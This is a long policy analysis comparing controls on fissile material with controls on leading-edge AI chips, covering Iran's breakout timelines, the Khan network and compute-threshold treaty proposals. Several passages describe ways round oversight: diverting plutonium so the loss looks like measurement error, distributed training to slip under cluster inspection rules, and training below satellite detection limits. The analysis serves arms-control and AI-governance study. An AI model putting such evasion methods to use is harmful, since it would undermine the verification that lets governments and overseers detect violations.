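The usual reply is that a determined target is already investing in ways around the control. Germany's experience supports this view. According to the Library of Congress, the German government was preparing for war and pursued synthetic rubber relentlessly while American officials were relying on Asian plantations. The Soviet Union would also have wanted its own uranium whatever Groves did with the Congolese mine. People now have the same argument about American export controls and China's efforts to make its own chip-printing machines.

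Both claims can be true of different countries, depending on how much more effort each could make. Suppose a country would need 15 years to build its own supply at its ordinary pace and eight with an all-out effort. If it is working at the ordinary pace, denial that prompts an all-out effort shortens the controllers' lead by seven years. If it is already making an all-out effort, denial doesn't shorten the lead, and continued sales would only add to the country's stockpile.

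The argument is therefore mostly about when to withhold the input. If an activity must not happen now, the controllers have to cut off supplies now, even though the target will then start trying to develop its own. But if they expect to need the ban in 20 years, they would be unwise to cut off supplies today over a trade dispute, because the target might have its own by then.

### What faster research changes

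AI systems that do research could shorten the build-around time, though by less than their speed suggests. Take a task that needs eight years of research followed by four of construction. If research runs a times faster and construction b times faster,

build-around time = 8 / a + 4 / b.

If research becomes ten times faster and construction doesn't speed up, the task takes 4.8 years (0.8 for research and 4 for construction) instead of 12. Even if research took no time, construction would still take four years.

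| Speed of research | Construction at its present speed | Construction twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 years | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |

When controllers need three years to respond, an actor whose research is ten times faster still loses if it builds at the present speed, but it narrowly wins if it builds twice as fast.

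Controllers may not see the research. If they first notice the project when the builders break ground, they have four years left whether the research took eight years or ten months. Faster research only makes those four years start sooner. The greater danger is that researchers with that much more capacity will look for another method, one that needs only a small plant and a few months of building, as the centrifuge eventually replaced the huge plants at Oak Ridge.

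Software has no construction stage that would give enforcers time to stop an attempt. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A ban on chips would therefore last no more than a few months unless AI research was also restricted. Inspectors could enforce those restrictions by interviewing the fairly small number of people able to advance the field, but Barnett expects this to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

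Physical industry will probably change more slowly. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have taken decades to mature, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without enormous factories. AI can improve a plant's design and construction schedule, but somebody still has to pour the concrete, make the tools and find the faults that appear only when the plant runs. Doing that work much faster would probably require robots that can do most of the building and also build more robots.

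Even a tenfold speedup in research may be too high an estimate, because much of research is waiting for experiments. If half of the eight years is spent on tests that AI cannot speed up, research takes 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 years and the whole task takes 8.4. Better theory might reduce the number of tests, as it might have spared BASF many of its catalyst experiments, but nobody knows by how much. An actor without advanced chips would also have fewer AI researchers than the controllers, who could use theirs to search satellite images and shipping records for signs of a bypass.

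AI will probably do least to speed up agreement between governments, which have to persuade ministers, allies and voters. Governments can shorten this step by agreeing on the response before there is a violation. For example, a treaty could provide that supplies to a violator stop a month after inspectors confirm a breach, unless the members vote otherwise. Suppose noticing, agreeing and stopping each take a year, and the violator can build its own supply in 2.8 years. The controllers would need three years, which is too long. Cutting the agreement step to a month would reduce their total to about 2.1 years, and they would stop the attempt in time.

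## Fissile material

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Governments have been trying to control it since 1945, and they have rarely tried harder to restrict anything. The restraint they seek is only partial. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members promise not to build any, and this inequality has always strained the treaty.

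### Who can make it

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Power stations usually need less than 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 20 percent or more as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a country that wants it for weapons has to separate it chemically from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. After the United States failed to corner uranium ore, enrichment and reprocessing became the places to look for a chokepoint.

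At least fourteen countries have built enrichment plants that were working in recent years: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, China, Japan, India, Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina, Iran and North Korea. Some of these plants are small. Fewer countries reprocess spent fuel. France, Russia, India, China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have reprocessing plants, and Japan has spent more than thirty years building a large one at Rokkasho.

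The commercial market looks more concentrated than this. Four companies do nearly all the enrichment that power stations buy. One is Russian, one is Chinese, one is French, and the fourth, Urenco, is a British-Dutch-German partnership. But a bomb programme needs very little enrichment by comparison. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) calculate that a plant able to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A government can also easily justify such a plant. Even if enriching at home costs three times the market price, it adds less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power, a modest premium for not depending on foreign suppliers.

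The main exporters have tried to stop new producers from appearing. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its members keep two lists. One covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, which members normally export only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. The other covers goods that also have ordinary uses, such as certain machine tools and strong metals. Members added it in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought many such goods for a secret weapons programme.

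The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, cannot punish anyone, and leaves each government to license its own exports. In 2008 its members exempted India from the inspection rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. The group also has no control over what a country makes for itself.

The worst leak came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco, one of the suppliers, in the Netherlands. After India's test he copied designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that now do most of the world's enrichment. He took the designs home and built the plant that supplied Pakistan's first bomb. Later he sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and reportedly dealt with North Korea too. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap. His theft helped four countries start enrichment programs, although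 no supplier government had decided to sell. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to control such exports and make private trafficking a crime, but poor states have struggled to enforce this.

### Two materials and several routes

Nobody has found a substitute for fissile material. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked the US Atomic Energy Commission whether scientific advances had made the plans for international control obsolete. Its acting chairman, Sumner Pike, replied that no discovery suggested atomic energy could be released on a large scale from any raw material except uranium or thorium. That is still true for weapons. The IAEA also monitors neptunium and americium, which might be usable in a bomb, but they too come from used reactor fuel.

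Pike was more worried about a new way to make the same materials. American researchers were trying to produce neutrons with electrical machines instead of reactors. If that worked on a large scale, a country could turn thorium into uranium-233, which can also sustain a chain reaction, without any natural uranium. It could also make plutonium without a reactor for inspectors to find. The Commission built a large prototype in California but gave up within a few years, partly because prospectors were finding so much uranium. Those finds had made the ore too plentiful to control, and they also removed the main reason to develop the machines.

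Having two materials to choose from, plutonium and enriched uranium, has helped determined governments, so controllers who block one have to expect attempts to make the other. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under a 1994 deal with the United States, then sought centrifuges to enrich uranium.

Lasers may provide another. Bostrom wanted to discourage research on them for this reason, and an analysis of an Australian process called SILEX supports his concern. According to Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016), a secret laser plant making one bomb's worth of material a year could be smaller and use less energy than one built with almost any current centrifuge. The process is hard to master, and many countries have tried laser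 enrichment and dropped it. But in 2025 the company developing SILEX applied for a licence to build a commercial plant in Kentucky. A working plant would show other governments that the method is worth the effort.

A nuclear weapon cannot work with less than a certain amount of fissile material, which makes the material a better input to control than computing power. But the plants that make it have no such minimum size, and they have become far smaller.

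### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around two sets of figures, both published in its safeguards glossary. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing and is not the same as a critical mass. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has the facilities, has tested the processes and has already made all the other parts.

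| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in other unused forms | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

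It is hard to detect the loss of such small amounts from a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed Rokkasho to do, and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent. The margin of error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A government could take a little at a time and hope the loss looked like measurement error, so the agency also uses cameras and seals and watches how the plant operates.

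The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that it should detect a diversion in about the time the state would need to convert the material. For low-enriched uranium, that is months. But a state that removed highly enriched uranium the day after a monthly inspection could have the metal parts ready before the inspectors came back. Even if an inspector noticed at once, other governments would have only one to three weeks to agree on a response and carry it out.

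Inspection therefore works best while a country has nothing close to weapons-grade material. The safest rule would ban countries from having any highly enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead lets its members enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes, as long as they declare the material and accept inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that Iran is the only member without nuclear weapons to have made and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent.

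### How the plants became easier to hide

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that enrichment plants might not always be huge, and within twenty years engineers had confirmed this. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the State Department on proliferation, wrote that wartime enrichment took nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit (reprinted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). By the 1960s, he wrote, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria, ran on a single diesel generator and made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought that in 2014 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

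Enrichment plants now lack almost all the features that used to reveal them. A diffusion plant needed its own large power supply and gave off a lot of heat, whereas a centrifuge plant uses little electricity, releases very little uranium and can look like any other factory. The Physics Today article concludes that sampling the air is impractical unless inspectors already know where the plant is.

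Inspectors can also look for the chemical plants that turn uranium into a gas, which has to happen before a centrifuge can enrich it. Kemp (2008) proposed this in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, because these plants may release more detectable particles than the centrifuges they supply. This applies the committee's argument that a state would have to hide several undertakings at once. The search helps only if the state hasn't already converted enough uranium at a site the inspectors know about.

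Centrifuges have also made declared plants more dangerous. A state can switch a plant from permitted reactor fuel to forbidden weapons material within days, and may use the same machines in the same hall for both. Physics Today calls this problem "rapid breakout", in which a state has its material before other governments have time to respond politically.

### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Four secret enrichment efforts show how the world has actually found out, and how much good it did.

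| Programme | What outsiders saw, and when | How far it had got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Almost nothing until inspectors arrived after the Gulf War of 1991 | A centrifuge effort begun in 1987 had just tested a machine | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Natanz, Iran | An exile group revealed the site in August 2002 | More than 15 years of secret work, with the plant still unfinished | Inspections, a pause from 2003, a restart in 2006, then UN sanctions |
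| Fordow, Iran | American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009, after their spies had watched it | Still under construction | Sanctions, then a deal in 2015 that stopped enrichment there |
| North Korea | Suspicions from 2002, but no plant until the government showed one to visiting Americans in November 2010 | A hall full of centrifuges, and two bomb tests already | More sanctions, more enrichment and more bombs |

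Routine inspections did not find the plant in any of the four cases. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong, because they had no right to look anywhere else. Iraq had put even more effort into an electromagnetic method from the Manhattan Project, which Western analysts overlooked because they thought it obsolete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information. Iran applied it for a little over two years after Natanz came to light, and again under the 2015 deal, but stopped in 2021.

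The two Iranian sites were much better for the controllers because both were discovered before they had enriched any uranium, which gave other governments years to act. Reaching a lasting agreement still took thirteen years from the discovery of Natanz. Iran's success in hiding its early work is less surprising given that a project with a 10 percent risk of exposure each year has about a one in five chance of staying secret for 15 years.

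North Korea's plutonium was easier to see than its uranium. Satellites could watch the reactor, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments had fourteen years of warning before the first test but failed to stop it because North Korea had little trade to lose and could threaten Seoul with artillery, which made force very risky. The centrifuges added a second source of material that outsiders could not measure. As late as July 2008, the public evidence consisted of reported traces of highly enriched uranium on some documents.

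### Iran's time to enough material for one weapon

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers tried to keep build-around time longer than response time. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) cites two former American officials, Jon Wolfsthal, who explained that a year was meant to allow time for an international response, and Robert Einhorn, who said that Iran should not be able to finish before others could intervene.

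| When | Time to enough material for one weapon | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least a year | The agreement's American negotiators |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | A State Department official |
| March 2023 | 10–15 days | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Shortly before June 2025 | 1–2 weeks | American intelligence |

The margin disappeared because President Trump withdrew the United States, one of the controllers, from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in July 2019, and by June 2025 it had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times what the agreement allowed. The agreement could not have preserved the margin for long in any case, since its main limits would have begun to expire in January 2026. By 2024 even a full return to those limits would no longer have restored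 the one-year margin, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and would have kept that experience even if it gave up its machines and uranium.

A state that has enough fissile material still needs time to build a weapon. Milley thought Iran would need several more months, and a State Department official put it at about a year. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American intelligence before the 2025 strikes expected Iran to need at least three months to build a deliverable weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant than the ones under inspection, so the well-known estimates were for the less likely route.

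For more than three years, Iran could have produced enough fissile material for a bomb within a week or two, but it did not. Inspections help explain why. Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that IAEA inspectors had regular access even when Iran needed almost no time to produce the material, so Iran could expect them to detect a rush to build a bomb.

Iran's government also seems to have wanted the ability to build a weapon more than the weapon itself. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, calls this hedging. After the regional war began in October 2023, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. For some months the threat probably made the United States more cautious. But as Iran's allies and air defences weakened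 during 2024, its leaders began to worry that boasting about the programme would provoke an attack. The article concludes that being close to a bomb made Iran less safe. If so, a state that starts a bypass is in most danger just before it succeeds, and it has good reason either to stop well short of that point or to complete the last steps quickly and in secret.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the missing uranium

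On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working.

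As far as anyone knows, the bombing did not destroy Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the bombing started. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Most of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that the tunnels are too deep even for the largest American bomb, so the United States hit only the entrances.

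Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, agreed that September on terms for new inspections, and cancelled them in November. It did let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite pictures and asked to visit, but Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that a draft agreement American officials read to reporters in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran would not send "a single atom" of the material abroad. The war remained unsettled.

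By then, inspectors had not entered any of the bombed sites for seventeen months. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the power station at Bushehr. The agency still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also could not count Iran's centrifuges, because in 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them.

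The bombing gained time but also brought inspections of Iran's uranium to an end. The Express Tribune (2026) carries a Reuters report that, before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that after the strikes they thought it would need nine months to a year. The second war did not change the estimate. Before the strikes, inspectors would probably have noticed missing material within weeks, leaving other governments some months to respond. Since then, nobody has checked Iran's uranium for longer than the nine to twelve months it was estimated to need. There is no public evidence that Iran has used the time to build a weapon, and in March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no organized programme to make one. But other governments now depend on their spies to detect such a programme, and on being willing to bomb again.

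### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. This is a remarkable success compared with the forecasts.

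Experts disagree about how much control of fissile material has contributed to nuclear restraint. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that the question has divided American specialists since 1945. One side wants to restrict supply, and the other wants to change governments' reasons for wanting bombs.

Kemp argues against relying on supply controls. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he explains that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with what had been the state of the art. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with resources now available to many or most developing countries. Most of the countries that could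 have gone on to build a bomb, including Italy and Sweden, did not. Kemp thinks they valued their trade and security ties with the United States more than a bomb, and that many regard doing without one as part of being a responsible country.

Japan is an even clearer example of a country that has the material but has not built weapons. It keeps roughly 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than a thousand significant quantities, and has advanced industry and dangerous neighbours. Since nobody is denying Japan the input, its restraint must have other causes, such as the American promise to defend it and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

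Kemp's evidence does not show that controls are useless, because many of the countries he counts could develop centrifuges openly, with good engineers and no sanctions. Libya bought parts from Khan's network and still never got a plant running, and Kemp accepts that technical barriers add to the difficulties of badly organized governments. Iran received its first centrifuge parts in 1987 and did not test a complete set of linked machines until 2006. Those nineteen years gave diplomats time to work, though they often wasted it. Controls matter most against terrorists, who could hardly build an enrichment plant and are not party to any treaty. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

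It may be impossible to separate the effect of controls from that of alliances and norms. Suppose that 40 states could build a bomb and half of them want to, which would make 20 nuclear powers if nobody interfered. Alliances and norms cut the share that wants one from half to a tenth, and controls stop half of those that still try, leaving two nuclear powers. If the alliances and norms are counted first, they prevent 16 nuclear powers and the controls only two. If the controls are counted first, they prevent ten and the alliances and norms eight. The two also reinforce each other. In the 1970s South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant under American pressure, which worked partly because the country depended on American troops. And governments find it easier to do without a bomb when inspectors can tell them that their neighbours have none.

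The dispute matters more the longer the restraint has to last. If most capable states refrain because they don't want nuclear weapons, their restraint depends on each new government feeling the same way. Suppose 30 states have been able to make fissile material for the past 55 years. In that time, four new countries built a bomb: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. At that rate, another would do so about every fourteen years. The world already had nuclear weapons and has survived their spread to these countries, but a ban on something irreversible would fail the first time a state broke it.

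## Leading-edge chips

Governments that wanted to restrain AI would probably start with chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of specialized processors, and very few companies can make the best ones. Researchers compare processors by counting them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Uranium enrichment plants became smaller and easier to hide over the decades, whereas leading-edge chip factories have become larger and more expensive. But chips are hard to use as a control for a different reason, because developers quickly learn to manage with fewer of them.

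### Who holds each stage of supply

A company designs the chip's circuits. A factory, or fab, prints them onto silicon with a lithography machine, which uses light to transfer the pattern. Other factories make stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. The last stage, packaging, joins the memory to the processor.

| Stage | Who holds it in 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei for the Chinese market | United States, China |
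| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale or yield | Taiwan |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that so few plants make new AI chips that governments could track every chip from the fab to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

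ASML's machines are probably the hardest part of the chain to copy. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength short enough to draw the finest circuits. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers. ASML also has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that focuses light through a layer of very pure water.

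A chip must pass through several stages of production, so a refusal to sell at any one of them is enough to block it, whereas rival suppliers of the same input must all refuse. Suppose the companies at each of four stages have an 80 percent chance of refusing for as long as a ban must last. If the stages were independent, the chance that at least one refusal lasts would be 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. They are not independent, since TSMC controls two of them and the same war or trade deal could affect all four. The calculation also covers only those who need new chips from this supply chain. Smugglers take chips that have already passed through every stage, and a country with its own, weaker version of each stage can do without these companies.

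The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have most of the power to withhold leading-edge chips. So far they have used it against particular customers, above all China, while their companies sold American developers as many chips as they could make. A long reflection would require them to refuse those developers too. It would also have to deal with the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, enough for about 200 clusters of 100,000.

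### Weaker chips, older machines and rented computing

A developer who cannot get the best chips can use more of the weaker ones. For example, 40,000 chips with a quarter of the speed of an H100 have the raw computing power of 10,000 H100s. The weaker chips use more electricity in total, and some of their speed goes to waste because more chips have to exchange results. This makes the project more expensive, but a government might well pay the difference.

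China already makes such chips with older lithography. Chipmakers label each generation of chip technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. TSMC began producing at 7 nanometres in 2018 and now produces at 2. Immersion DUV machines can reach 7 nanometres if the fab exposes the same layer several times. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. Low and colleagues think China can't effectively go beyond 7 nanometres without EUV. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that Chinese companies are also trying to get more out of older chips through better packaging and by designing whole systems together.

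An eight-year lag is little help to a ban on dangerous systems, because the ban has to cover every chip that could train one. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialized AI chips and leave open whether somebody could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

Developers can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing anything. Controllers can stop this more easily than they can recover chips from an owner, because the data centre's operator can cut off a customer at once. But the operator has to know who the customer is. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare for international AI agreements or for verifying them, only two would require computing providers to check their customers' identities, and only one would restrict access by countries outside the agreement.

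### How quickly the need for chips is falling

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. If algorithms improve at the rates Barnett cites, 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a project that now needs 100,000 H100-equivalents could soon need far fewer.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Down to 10,000 | Down to 1,000 | Down to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
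| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

In December 2026, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of how much computing power leading models take. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI, and outsiders had generally assumed that they took more computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that since June the company has recommended regulating large developers' models starting at 10²⁵ operations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that much recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could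 miss some capable models.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 H100s working for three months.

| Operations | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
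| 10²⁴ | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a stated number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would have permitted most 2026 Claude models, while 10²⁴ would have banned many of them. But a violator could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month with only 1,000 H100s.

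In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models and that the strongest ones could have used more computing power. He guesses that one of the strongest took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this by about two-thirds. If so, a violator would still need about 10²⁶ operations for an equally strong model, but the margin would be much smaller than the designers of these agreements expected.

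An evader's need would probably fall more slowly than the table implies, because many new techniques save a lot of computation only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An evader with few chips would gain less from such a technique than a large company would.

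Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, a group with as much research labour as a leading company but only a tenth of its computing power progresses about 35 percent as fast (0.1^0.45). The group would take about six years to reduce the number of chips it needs from 100,000 to 10,000, compared with 2.1 years for the company. Tadepalli concludes that regulators have good reason to restrict the computing power companies use for research. But the delay disappears if the group can read or steal what better-equipped researchers discover.

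Some developers have proposed limiting AI by a measure other than computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike computing power, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, though it leaves out the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and follow instructions. A limit on loss can help willing companies slow down together, but it could not replace control of chips, because nobody can withhold loss from a company that refuses to slow down.

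### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training a model takes far more computing power than using it. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, are repeatedly adjusted. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing a million tokens with the finished model takes 2 × 10¹⁷, or one thirty-millionth as many.

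Memory usually determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, because the chips have to hold all the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen H100s could hold them. A company that serves millions of users needs far more. Control of chips can therefore limit how widely people use a model, but it can hardly stop a small group from running a few copies.

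A developer that has trained a model also has far more chips than it needs to run one copy. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could run about 2,500 copies of a one-terabyte model as soon as training ended. If the model can do AI research, those copies could look for ways to train its successor with fewer chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrain models that can automate AI research, even if they are not directly dangerous. Some models also become more capable when they work on a problem for longer. Barnett thinks governments may therefore have to monitor how people run models, although the most dangerous uses might need so much computing power that they are only possible on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

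Another technique, distributed training, could undermine rules based on cluster size. Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, clusters in different places share the work and exchange results less often. If a treaty required inspectors in every cluster of more than 5,000 chips, ten clusters of 1,000 could do the work of one cluster of 10,000 without inspectors, though perhaps less efficiently.

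Distributed training doesn't reduce the total number of chips a project needs, so a complete register of chips would still protect against it. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, since it would put inspectors in many more businesses and universities.

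Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including tampering with chip monitoring and governments' refusal to accept inspection. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and distributed training. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse all concern software: continued algorithmic progress, a new and more efficient approach to AI, and the development or release of dangerous or autonomous models. Controlling chips is useful mainly for preventing these five and does much less to repair the damage afterwards.

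### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop misuse of the chips they monitor, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find chips that are already hidden. The third task is the first to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because unknown sites become much harder to find, while inspectors can still watch the chips they know about.

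The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Finding where a chip is located is harder than finding who owns it. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

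Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites have cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Smaller sites are also much more numerous. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. If a test wrongly flagged 2 percent of lawful sites, inspectors would get 7 to 27 false alarms from the large sites and 200 to 600 from the wider group. Electricity records would also produce false alarms, since many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small cluster.

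A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s, the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that, so a patient developer could have trained them at a site near or below this detection limit.

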